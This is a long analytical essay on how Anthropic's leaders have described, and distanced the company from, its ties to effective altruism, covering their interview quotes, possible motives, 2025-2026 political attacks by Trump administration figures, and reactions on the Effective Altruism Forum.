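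Selling the shares would do more than a wall to reduce a funder's financial dependence on Anthropic. A charity or donor-advised fund that sells its Anthropic stock as soon as it can and buys a broad mix of investments no longer loses money when a report damages the company. Donors may still feel loyal to their employer, but the grants would stop depending on its share price. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer removed their personal profit, but as long as the nonprofit keeps the stake, the money available for its grants rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

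Pledging shares has the same limit. One employee who promised half their equity to charity said personal wealth had not been much of a motive, but accepted that they were still biased because their donations depended on Anthropic's success. A donor who hopes to save thousands of lives with the proceeds might even find it harder to wish for a lower share price than a shareholder who wants a bigger house.

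Safety groups can also protect themselves by capping how much they accept from any one company's shareholders. Shorb told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too much on a single funder. Many learned this in November 2022, when FTX's grants suddenly stopped. A cap means turning down money that could pay for useful work, which will be harder once the money is on offer. Most of Anthropic's staff cannot transfer their shares until the spring, so the groups have a few months to set their rules first.

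## What Anthropic's leaders have said about effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have rarely discussed these ties in public. Since 2023, reporters have quoted about half a dozen sentences on effective altruism from Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell, and critics have based an accusation of dishonesty on them. Whether the accusation is justified depends a good deal on the exact wording.

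### The statements in order

In 2022, some months before FTX collapsed, Daniela Amodei spoke warmly of her brother as "a very early GiveWell fan" on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. She also said they had both wanted to help people since they were very small. She was describing a habit of giving rather than membership of any group, but she evidently saw no need to avoid the subject.

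By the following summer, the movement's best-known donor was awaiting trial. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) described the several weeks he spent at the company for the New York Times. Some staff used effective altruists' jargon or wore clothes from EA conferences to the office, and Roose found the ties between Anthropic and EA organisations hard to keep track of. Ten days later, on 21 July 2023, Dario Amodei appeared on Hard Fork, the New York Times podcast Roose co-hosted, in *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023). According to Shultz, Amodei said he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

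In March 2025, Wired published the remarks that caused the trouble. Asked about effective altruism, Daniela Amodei said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She added, "I don't identify with that terminology," and "My impression is that it's a bit of an outdated term." Askell said that she had "definitely" met effective altruists at Anthropic, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

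Wired's reporter challenged these answers in the article, immediately noting that Daniela Amodei was married to Karnofsky, that he had joined Anthropic that January, and that many others remained engaged with the movement. After Askell's quotation, the reporter added a note about William MacAskill.

A year later, Daniela Amodei gave a friendlier answer in a TIME cover story on Anthropic, published in about March (TIME, 2026). She compared the relationship with effective altruism to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" but have no political affiliation. "That's more how I would think about it," she said. It isn't clear whether she meant herself, the two siblings or the company.

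Dario Amodei's later denials are harder to trace to his exact words. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) says he has "insisted he's not a member" in press interviews, and links to a Vanity Fair article without quoting it. According to 凤凰网's summary of the November 2026 Times investigation, he declined to be interviewed for it and had publicly said he was not an effective altruist but agreed with some of the movement's ideas. He said nearly the same thing on Hard Fork, so the summary may well be referring to that remark.

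Paraphrases have gone further than what he said. The eNCA report says he distanced himself from the movement, but the caption under his photograph on the same page says he denied "any link". The report does not quote him, so nothing in it supports the caption. A denial of any link would be plainly false, given his pledge and his guest post for GiveWell, but critics should not fault him for it unless someone can show that he made it.

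### Three answers to Wired

Daniela Amodei's statement that she is not "the expert" on effective altruism is literally true, since her husband, Karnofsky, is more of an expert than she is. She may simply have been telling the reporter to ask somebody else. But a reader who knew nothing more would think she knew little about effective altruism and had no particular connection with it.

Daniela Amodei knows effective altruism very well by the standards of the public or of most technology executives. Her 2017 wedding page explained it to guests in one line, which was about as good a short definition as the movement itself has produced. TIME reports that she and her brother Dario both began donating to GiveWell in their twenties. The kindest explanation for her underrating her knowledge is that people who live with experts tend to do so, and she may sincerely feel like an amateur compared with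 her husband, GiveWell's co-founder.

Her statement that she does not identify with the terminology is much harder to dispute. Only she can say what she identifies with, and nobody seems to have found an example of her calling herself an effective altruist. She could have been excited about the movement in 2017 without joining it, or become less enthusiastic afterwards.

Her wording is odd, because people usually identify with a movement or a set of beliefs, not with "terminology". Strictly speaking, she distanced herself only from the words, but many readers would have concluded that she did not share the outlook.

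Wired did not print the question, so it is unclear whether she answered it. If the reporter asked about Anthropic's ties to the movement rather than her own beliefs, she changed the subject, because how she labels herself has no bearing on who works at the company or who paid for its first models.

Her least defensible statement was that effective altruism is "a bit of an outdated term." She offered it as an impression, so it is hard to call it a lie, but it was a claim about the world, not only about herself. The term had lost a lot of prestige but was still in use. In March 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism still used the name, as did the movement's conferences and online forum, and the Centre's head, Zachary Robinson, was an Anthropic trustee. In October 2026 The Economist ran a cover story about effective altruism, as Shultz mentions.

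She could have been right about her own circle. After FTX collapsed, some people who still agreed with effective altruists stopped using the name, and if most of her friends were among them, the name may well have sounded old-fashioned to her. But Wired's readers could not have known that she meant only her circle, and could easily have concluded that the movement had more or less dissolved.

None of Daniela Amodei's answers is a provable lie, but together they sound like they came from somebody who has only vaguely heard of effective altruism, and she knows it much better than that. The reporter may have taken the quotes from different parts of a long conversation or left out a qualification. If the article did cut something important, Anthropic could have pointed this out, but it does not seem to have done so. She could have said "I'm not one myself, but plenty of our early people are,"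 which would have been just as short without being misleading.

### Askell and the "theme"

Askell conceded more. She confirmed that there were effective altruists at Anthropic, which suggests she wasn't trying to hide them. But by saying she had "met people here" who are effective altruists, she understated the connection and made it sound incidental. Askell had herself signed the Giving What We Can pledge in its early days.

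Whether she was right that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation depends on what she meant by a theme. As far as anyone has shown, it was not an official one, since Anthropic's best-known documents do not present the company as an EA project. But the evidence suggests that a newcomer would have noticed it, at least in the early years. Roose noticed it within weeks, and when Vendrov worked there his colleagues discussed existential risk over lunch. By March 2025 the company was many times larger, and the theme may have been less obvious to a visitor.

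Askell may also have been comparing Anthropic with organisations that exist to promote effective altruism. By that standard, a company that builds and sells AI models would look fairly ordinary. Readers of Wired were more likely to compare it with Microsoft. The employee who discussed Anthropic's EA "flavour" online in 2025 made both comparisons. Askell's remark fits the first but leaves out the second, which would have surprised readers.

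### An ideology without a party

Daniela Amodei's comparison with politics is more accurate than anything she told Wired, because in it she acknowledges common ground. Many Americans who call themselves independents vote for the same party at every election, so they aren't neutral even though they don't belong to the party.

The comparison works less well for effective altruism, which has no formal membership and counts anyone who applies its principles as a participant. By that definition, someone who shares enough of the ideology has already joined. Daniela Amodei does not have to accept that definition or the label. But her brother was among the first to sign the pledge list, which is the closest thing effective altruism has to a membership roll.

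Readers also learn little about the company from her comparison. Suppose an independent voter married a founder of the party's main fund, hired several of its activists and started a business with money from its largest donors. The voter could truthfully deny belonging to the party, but a reporter would want to hear about those ties. TIME's reporters included much of this context in the paragraph that contains her answer. They begin with the company's "deep roots" in effective altruism, then mention Karnofsky, MacAskill and the founders' giving pledge. They also note that the Amodeis have never publicly embraced the EA label.

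Dario Amodei sounded sympathetic to effective altruism in 2023, while his sister sounded disdainful in 2025 and guardedly sympathetic in 2026. Since the two may feel differently about the movement, it is fairer to compare her two interviews with each other. She declined the label both times, but in 2025 she treated the term as outdated, and in 2026 she granted that there was some overlap of ideas, which was roughly her brother's position in 2023. Even that change could partly reflect which few sentences reporters chose to print.

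### What they denied and what they left out

Of the four things that "an EA company" can mean, the leaders' statements deal mostly with identification and shared ideas:

| Statement | Identification | Ties | Shared ideas | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | Denied for himself | Not addressed | Affirmed for "a lot of it" | Not addressed |
| Daniela Amodei, 2025 | Denied for herself | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
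| Amanda Askell, 2025 | Affirmed for some staff | Not addressed, beyond those staff | Played down as "not a theme" | Not addressed |
| Daniela Amodei, 2026 | Affiliation denied | Not addressed | Affirmed "in some ways" | Not addressed |

The outright denials are therefore about whether the effective altruist label fits two people. No Anthropic executive seems to have said explicitly that Anthropic is not an EA company. Askell came closest, but Wired described her as an early employee, not an executive.

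The leaders' silence about ties to effective altruism hurts their credibility most, because the ties are the easiest of these things to prove. Readers who see effective altruism called an outdated term and later learn about the trustees, the early investors and the shared house will feel misled, even though nobody denied any of it.

Anthropic's leaders have also not made the denial they could make with most confidence, which is that nobody in the movement gives the company orders. There is very little evidence that anyone does, and Karnofsky's part in dropping the promise to pause is evidence against it. An executive could say this plainly, then name the company's ties to the movement, and have nothing to retract later. That answer would be less convenient in a short interview, where a list of relatives and investors tends to become the headline.

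Some critics exaggerate the Amodeis' connection to effective altruism. Curi and Caputo obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House in September 2026, in which a political adviser to President Trump names both Amodeis among the people who "built" the EA network. The memo overstates the connection at least as much as the Wired quotations understate it. Dario Amodei made an early pledge, wrote a guest post and gave Open Philanthropy some technical advice, which makes him an early participant in effective altruism but not one of its builders. The case for calling his sister a builder is weaker still.

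Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* is fairer than either. It reports that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, but still treats their "very public entanglement with it" as important. Most of the evidence against the Amodeis does come from things they or their associates published, so they would have had a hard time concealing the connection by 2025.

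### The language the company uses instead

Anthropic's leaders explain the company's purpose by talking about its mission, which lets them describe why it was founded and what it does without mentioning effective altruism. They don't seem to have switched to this language from an earlier one, because there is no sign that Anthropic ever publicly called itself an effective altruist company.

An interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations told Dario Amodei that a cynic would call "mission first" marketing, and asked for examples of how the mission had affected the company's products and strategy. Amodei began with what he and his future co-founders had noticed at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020: fairly simple algorithms got better at all kinds of mental tasks when given more data and computing power. He started with a technical discovery, whereas a critic would start with GiveWell and the house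 on Delano Avenue. The discovery probably explains more about why the company exists, because plenty of people were worried about AI in 2020, but very few of them had seen at first hand how quickly the models would improve.

Daniela Amodei has described the early staff in a similar way. In an interview with the investment firm Sixth Street, she said she was struck by how many disciplines they came from, and mentioned political scientists, ethicists, biologists and her own degree in literature. This is compatible with Nolan's report that many of them came from effective altruism, since a biologist can also be an effective altruist. But describing the same forty people by their degrees instead of their convictions gives a very different picture of them.

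The first of Anthropic's stated values is to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". This wording is much closer to the language of effective altruism than what the company's leaders say in interviews. Companies usually promise in their values to do some good or to put the customer first, but Anthropic asks its staff to do as much good as possible, for everybody, over the long run, which is close to a definition of longtermist effective altruism. The value is better evidence of shared ideas than the phrase "long-term benefit of humanity" in Anthropic's legal purpose, because lawyers rarely draft a company's purpose to require maximising anything except profit. However, nobody has pointed to a decision that Anthropic made differently because of this value.

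With outsiders, Anthropic uses a less philosophical phrase, "race to the top". Fortune (2025) reported in August that Dario Amodei wanted such a race, in which one company takes a precaution in public and its rivals follow. The alternative is a race to the bottom, with companies releasing products as fast as they can regardless of the risks. His examples of the race to the top were the Responsible Scaling Policy and Anthropic's openly shared safety research, such as its work on interpreting what happens inside models.

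A customer or a senator can follow this argument without holding any view about future generations. It also predicts that rivals will copy Anthropic's precautions, which people can check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year of Anthropic's first one. The argument looks less favorable to Anthropic after February 2026, when the company withdrew its own promise to pause, because rivals can copy the withdrawal too.

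Amodei's vocabulary changes again when he addresses Washington. In October 2025, responding to what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's positions, he wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". He said that powerful AI should benefit "the American people" and that the United States should keep its lead. An effective altruist committed to impartiality would not naturally frame the goal in national terms, but might well do so when writing to the US government.

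The same statement says there are "risks we will not take, even if they would make money". Anthropic's critics among effective altruists and rationalists want to know which risks those are.

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei distinguished himself from some of the people who share his fears about AI. He warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI's risks "in a quasi-religious way". He did not direct this criticism at effective altruists as a group, although it is easy to read as further distancing because the movement's opponents often accuse it of quasi-religious thinking. Immediately after the warning, he credited the many people who had been thinking about the risks soberly and analytically for years. Many who fit that description are effective altruists or rationalists, including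 at least two of his former housemates, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky.

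## Why the company might keep its distance, and whether it helped

Nobody at Anthropic has said publicly why its leaders avoid the effective altruist label, and no published internal document or testimony settles the question. Any account of their motives therefore relies on a few indirect remarks, the order of events and guesswork. The motives may also overlap, and someone who disagrees with part of a movement and also worries about customers may not know which matters more.

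### Six possible motives

The FTX scandal is the obvious explanation, though only the timing supports it. Daniela Amodei spoke warmly of GiveWell in 2022, before the exchange collapsed, and in July 2023, eight months after the collapse, her brother Dario said he was not an effective altruist. Anthropic had more to fear from the association than most companies, because Bankman-Fried had led its second funding round. Still, Dario might have given the same answer in 2021 if a reporter had asked him.

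The dates rule out some other triggers. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman four months after Amodei's denial, so the backlash against effective altruists on that board can't have caused the denial, though it may have encouraged later ones. Wired published Daniela Amodei's remarks in March 2025, seven months before the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, so that accusation can't have prompted them.

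Anthropic may plausibly have kept its distance to avoid putting off business customers, but there is very little evidence for this. A bank choosing an AI supplier presumably cares about reliability and data protection, and may not want to hear about the far future. Anthropic does think controversy can hurt its sales. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts. But that warning was about the Pentagon dispute, and no customer seems to have said publicly that effective altruism put them off.

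There is better evidence that Anthropic wants to stay on good terms with Washington. In its prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company acknowledges that its "stated values" and its executives' statements have drawn criticism from influential politicians. It told investors that it might face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. If Anthropic believes this, it has good reason to avoid an unpopular label like effective altruism.

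Yet Anthropic also told investors that it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy. Its leaders have declined only the effective altruist label and kept the opinions that annoy the administration most. If they mainly wanted to placate Washington, they would probably have dropped those opinions first.

The share listing gave Anthropic another reason to seem ordinary. Mowshowitz inferred from the filing that the company wants to claim a big mission but also "sound as much as possible like a normal company". The opening page of the prospectus describes the trustees' expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and "social enterprise", the last of which presumably covers a former managing director of GiveWell. But the risk factors run to about 94 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that normal companies don't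 give about their products. The listing is too recent to explain what Dario Amodei said in 2023, although Anthropic was already raising money from private investors then.

The leaders may disagree with effective altruism. Dario Amodei told Hard Fork that he was sympathetic to "a lot of it", which implies that he rejects some of it, but he does not seem to have said which parts. The best clue is in his January 2026 essay, where he wrote that when worries about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". In his view, they put people off by sounding like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanded drastic measures that the evidence did not support. He thought it was clear even then that a backlash would follow and that the issue would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked".

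This is the closest anyone at Anthropic has come to stating a motive. Amodei thought these people were wrong, but he also had a strategic concern that they were making a serious subject politically toxic. However, he does not name effective altruism in the passage, and his description fits some rationalists at least as well, such as Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

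Finally, the leaders may not want to tie the company to any identity. Daniela Amodei's comparison with people who agree with parts of an ideology but belong to no party suggests this. It would be a reasonable policy for an employer of more than 5,000 people, most of whom are probably not effective altruists and never agreed to represent a philosophy. But Anthropic does present itself to investors as committed to AI safety, a contested identity that has hurt it more in Washington than any other label.

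A combination of two reasons best fits the dates. FTX made the effective altruist label damaging just as national newspapers were starting to cover Anthropic, and the Amodeis had enough reservations about the movement to decline the label honestly. This is also an inference, and a few candid emails from 2023 could disprove it.

### "Fear-mongering" and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, attacked Anthropic's motives before he emphasized its connection to effective altruism. In 2025 the administration tried to use a federal budget bill to bar enforcement of almost any state or local AI law for ten years, and Dario Amodei publicly opposed it. A hostile review on LessWrong, *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, describes Sacks complaining at the time about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

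That October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it, such as rules whose costs a large firm can bear but a start-up cannot. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Lee (2025), in the opinion column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, interpreted the post as an escalation of a frustration that had been building for months.

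Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei rebutted the charge and sought common ground with Vice President JD Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

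Sacks's post did not mention effective altruism, and Anthropic's early ties to the movement are some evidence against the post's accusation of cynicism. If Amodei was worrying about AI in 2007, as his school friend remembers, and spent years afterwards among people who shared that fear, he can't have invented the fear to protect a company founded in 2021. He could still be sincere and favour rules that happen to hurt his rivals, so the history does not disprove the accusation. But an executive who plays down that history gives up a decent answer to it.

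In November 2025 Sacks argued that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups funded by effective altruist billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces Sacks's figures to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and estimates that a few donors have given them more than $1 billion. The donors she names are Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The first three invested in Anthropic during its first two years.

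Sacks cited polls as evidence that the money had worked: 83% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in too many ways for this to show what the donations did. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. Weiss-Blatt's map is better as evidence that a small circle of donors pays for much of the field, which many effective altruists also worry about.

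### The Pentagon takes up the phrase

In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, brought effective altruism into a dispute about military contracts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

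In the announcement reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026), Hegseth accused the company and Amodei of being "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". By then Amodei had been declining the label for more than two years. Objecting to mass surveillance also doesn't require being an effective altruist, since civil-liberties groups on the left and right have opposed it for decades.

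The dispute is still in court. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. But a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

That month several AI executives called for slower development, and the administration responded with a campaign against effective altruism in general. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes officials casting effective altruists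 as "the enemy".

The movement is easy to caricature. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left, 75% were white, nearly 69% were male and the average age was 32. She interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. If so, it had not succeeded by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

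### "The Anthropic knot"

In the week of 21 September 2026, a memo aiming the campaign at Amodei personally began circulating in the White House. Its writer, whom Curi and Caputo do not name, was a Trump political adviser outside the White House staff. eNCA later called it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was.

The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. Using the phrase "The Anthropic knot", the memo linked Dario Amodei to his sister and her husband, who had led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. It also placed Amodei at the foundation of the effective altruism movement.

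These descriptions distort real ideas. Effective altruists who accept impartiality give a foreigner the same weight as a fellow citizen, not more. Some do fund work on shrimp welfare, because farms kill so many shrimp, and longtermists care a great deal about people who don't exist yet. Amodei's best-documented gift as a young man, though, went to vaccines for children.

The memo also covered abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds". Curi and Caputo note that its author did not directly connect any of these topics to Amodei. The author did not link them to Bankman-Fried either, but made sure to mention him. A hurried reader would still associate Amodei with the whole list, which was probably the purpose.

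Digital minds was the only item on which the memo could have cited Anthropic's own work. Its constitution for Claude discusses the model's "psychological security" and treats its moral status as uncertain. Critics elsewhere had already objected to this, but the memo relied on family ties instead.

One source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei represented a "globalist approach to innovation" that conflicted with the president's agenda. Months earlier, when some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with Trump, White House officials advised against it. A senior official explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

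Hostility to effective altruism extended beyond Trump's allies. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur, who said of effective altruists, "What they believe is crazy. And it's dangerous." The donor has money in an AI company and so may be biased, but the remark shows that the effective altruist label could still be a liability under a Democratic president.

Days later another hostile brief went to the White House, timed for a dinner between Trump and Amodei on 27 September. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, reports that its origin is unclear and that it imitated the president's style, including "WRONG!" in capitals. Whoever wrote it accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties", and cited the Pentagon dispute as proof that he did not trust the president. Curi's account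 of the brief doesn't mention effective altruism. The writer presumably chose what would most annoy Trump, and may have thought that accusing Amodei of personal disloyalty would be more effective than linking him to effective altruism.

Neither document prevented Amodei's dinner with Trump, though either may have affected how Trump listened to him. Constantin (2026), in *Let's go and let's win*, reports that hours before the dinner Trump had said of AI, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win.'"

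### Opinion columns around the listing

Most of the fiercest commentary on Anthropic and effective altruism in 2026 was opinion based on much the same public facts. On the right, the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, David Strom (2026), a columnist at the conservative site HotAir, wrote that much of the company's original funding came from a round that Bankman-Fried led. He described the groups now calling for AI regulation as "a clan" whose independence is "entirely made up".

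Strom is right about the funding, but FTX's shares carried no votes and its bankruptcy estate sold them all in 2024, so the investment is weak evidence of who influences Anthropic now. People at different organisations can also be friends and still act independently.

Andrew Orlowski made the broadest version of the charge months before the listing, in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, published on the British site spiked. He found it "tempting to think of the company as an EA vehicle" that happens to make AI models, citing the Amodeis' early interest, Karnofsky's marriage, the first investors and Claude's constitution. Most of these are ties, whereas "vehicle" implies that the movement directs the company, and Orlowski does not identify anyone in the movement who has given Anthropic an instruction.

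The day after trading began, the philosopher Stock, who writes for the commentary site UnHerd, wrote in *Effective Altruism's big payday* (2026) that being an effective altruist "is not compulsory at Anthropic — but it probably helps." She cites the bosses' personal ties and Vendrov's recollection of a recruiter asking him to pledge his equity. Both are relevant to the small company of 2022, but they are weak evidence about hiring or promotion in 2026. Her more interesting argument is about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whatever produces the most good. She thinks utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that what benefits them also benefits everyone. Anthropic's staff are at obvious risk of this, since many of them may believe that a higher share price will save lives.

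Criticism that focused more on wealth than on Trump's politics was just as harsh. Shultz subtitled his newsletter on the listing "Wall Street is making some very weird people very wealthy", which is similar to what the senior White House official said about Amodei. In Fortune, the economist and social entrepreneur Elizabeth Scharpf accused Silicon Valley of using effective altruism for "moral laundering".

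Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, argues that development economists had worked out how to test anti-poverty programmes years before the movement existed, and that a promise to give away billions does not excuse recklessness now. She is largely right about the economics. Early charity evaluators relied heavily on randomised trials of the kind that won Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee the 2019 Nobel Prize. But there is nothing wrong with borrowing a good method, and the movement took shape largely among philosophers at Oxford, not in Silicon Valley. Her complaint about recklessness is more serious. She finds it paradoxical that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands to drop its guardrails and then warned investors that its own technology might endanger humanity.

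Scharpf also noted the awkward timing of *The Altruists*, a Netflix drama series about Bankman-Fried and the FTX fraud, which was released on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Four years after FTX collapsed, the scandal was still associated with effective altruism.

### Whether the distancing worked

Distancing failed to protect the company from political opponents. The grant disclosures, the pledge list and the wedding page were all public, so anyone looking for something to use against the company could connect the Amodeis to effective altruism in an afternoon, whatever the company said. Hegseth and the author of the memo both made the connection.

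The distancing did get Anthropic's side into the coverage. Curi and Caputo included Daniela Amodei's and Askell's remarks to Wired in the same article as the memo. Scribner reported the deep ties among early staff and funders but added that neither Amodei had identified as an effective altruist. Even Stock mentioned Dario Amodei's denial. Careful readers therefore learned that the leaders reject the description, but the rejection usually appeared within a line or two of facts that make it look strained.

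Before 2023, critics could fault Anthropic only for its odd associations. The denials may also have let them accuse it of concealment. Shultz's claim that some staff are "hiding in plain sight" would make little sense if the company's leaders talked freely about their history.

However, nobody can know how Anthropic would have fared if its leaders had embraced the label. Hegseth might have written "effective altruist" instead of complaining about rhetoric, and the memo's author might have been able to open with a quotation from Amodei. Some customers, recruits and investors who never read about the wedding page may have taken the denials at face value. Distancing could have worked quite well on them, but no record would show that it had.

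Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for slower AI development in September 2026, but the memo singled out Amodei. His ties to effective altruism may have made him an easier target. However, he had also fought the Pentagon and opposed the administration on state laws, and Trump's allies disliked his politics, so comparing him with the other three can't show how much the ties mattered.

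The potentially most damaging attacks on Anthropic had the least to do with effective altruism. Sacks was angry about state regulation, and the Pentagon wanted different contract terms. A company with the same policies but no link to the movement would probably have had both disputes. This limits how much distancing could have helped, and suggests that being open about the ties might have done Anthropic less harm than its leaders feared.

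Investors gave no sign of being put off by Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. The company's distancing may have contributed to that, or investors may have focused on its revenue and not cared whether its founders call themselves effective altruists. People willing to buy shares after reading that the product might endanger humanity seem unlikely to be deterred by a philosophy of charitable giving.

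A survey experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could show corporate buyers or investors a profile of an AI company, mention its leaders' effective altruism to a random half of them, and compare how willing the two halves were to do business with it. That would measure how much the label deters those audiences today, but not how much it would have deterred them in the months after FTX collapsed, when Dario Amodei first publicly declined the label.

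## How effective altruists and rationalists reacted

On 30 March 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, responded to the remarks Wired had just printed with a post accusing Anthropic of playing down how close it was to EA. Its title borrowed a phrase from OpenAI's board, which had accused Sam Altman of not being "consistently candid". The post received 88 comments.

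The critic listed the early pledges, the shared house, the trustees, the investors and the staff who had come from EA organisations. The list also included Anthropic's hiring of somebody to lead work on "model welfare", the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. The critic thought hardly anyone outside EA discussed this question.

The critic objected that the quotations suggested there were no strong ties to EA, when Anthropic's leaders could have said that "many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles". The critic did not object to the Amodeis declining the label, and did not want Anthropic to present itself as an EA organisation. But the critic argued that a company that was evasive about something so easy to check would be harder to trust when the stakes were higher.

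### Whether the quotations misled anyone

The company's most persistent defender pointed out that the quarrel was about two quotations totaling 44 words. The defender also argued that the pledges and the shared house dated from years earlier, when effective altruism was a very different community, so Daniela Amodei could sincerely find the term outdated. The defender added that Wired's readers learned about the connection anyway, because the article mentioned the EA investors. The critic answered that the reporter had included that information to challenge the quotations. That seems right, so Anthropic can't take credit for the fair picture Wired's readers got.

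Another commenter fairly objected that the title implied a pattern while the post described a single interview. The critic also inferred that Anthropic had made "a communications decision" to keep its distance, but a few sentences chosen by a journalist are weak evidence for that. Daniela Amodei's more forthcoming answer to TIME a year later also fits poorly with a fixed policy of denial.

Someone else compared Anthropic to a company that happens to be full of Mormons, which is quite different from one that calls itself a Mormon company. Most of the public would judge a company by what it calls itself. An EA charity might close and give its money to another charity that it decided does more good, but a business with shareholders can't. The comparison gives Anthropic a good reason to avoid calling itself an EA company, but it doesn't justify being vague about how many effective altruists work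 there.

The Anthropic employee who took part in the discussion thought the quotations gave "a pretty misleading picture of Anthropic when taken in isolation" and would not have said them. The employee also asked for some charity, saying it is very hard to look good when a journalist is searching for the most hypocritical thing you have ever said. This comment should probably carry the most weight on whether the quotations were misleading, since its author knew the company from the inside and had no obvious reason to embarrass it.

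### Evasion and trust

Several effective altruists thought honesty would have been better public relations. One, whose tweet about the interview prompted part of the discussion, argued that evasive answers confirm what hostile critics already believe, and that Anthropic had little to lose by being open because hardly anybody cared about EA except effective altruists and a few people acting in bad faith. Another commenter replied that plenty of people in Silicon Valley's AI companies had a low opinion of EA, especially since the FTX fraud and Altman's dismissal. The first commenter admitted overstating this somewhat, but guessed that only about 20% of people in technology had even heard of the movement.

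The Trump administration's attacks in 2026 were evidence against that guess, so being open would have had some downside, but being evasive did not prevent the attacks.

Others saw the interview as a test of character. One commenter had been inclined to defend Anthropic, thinking that armchair critics ignored the hard trade-offs its leaders faced, but the quotations changed this person's mind. The commenter argued that leaders who hope to handle great power without being corrupted by it should find it fairly easy not to distort the truth in an interview.

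A more cynical reader did not see why anyone was surprised. The reader argued that nearly all executives of large companies talk like this, so hearing it from Anthropic's executives was no reason to think worse of them. The reader compared belief in EA to a flu vaccine, which helps but leaves plenty of people ill, and thought too many effective altruists treated it like the measles vaccine, which lets people stop worrying. In the reader's view, the FTX fraud should already have taught them otherwise, because Bankman-Fried was not the only effective altruist involved.

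The cynic's argument, that the Amodeis talk like other executives because money and competition affect them in the same way, excuses them as individuals. But if this is right, it weakens the usual reason for wanting Anthropic at the front of the AI race, which is that its leaders will resist pressures that other executives give in to.

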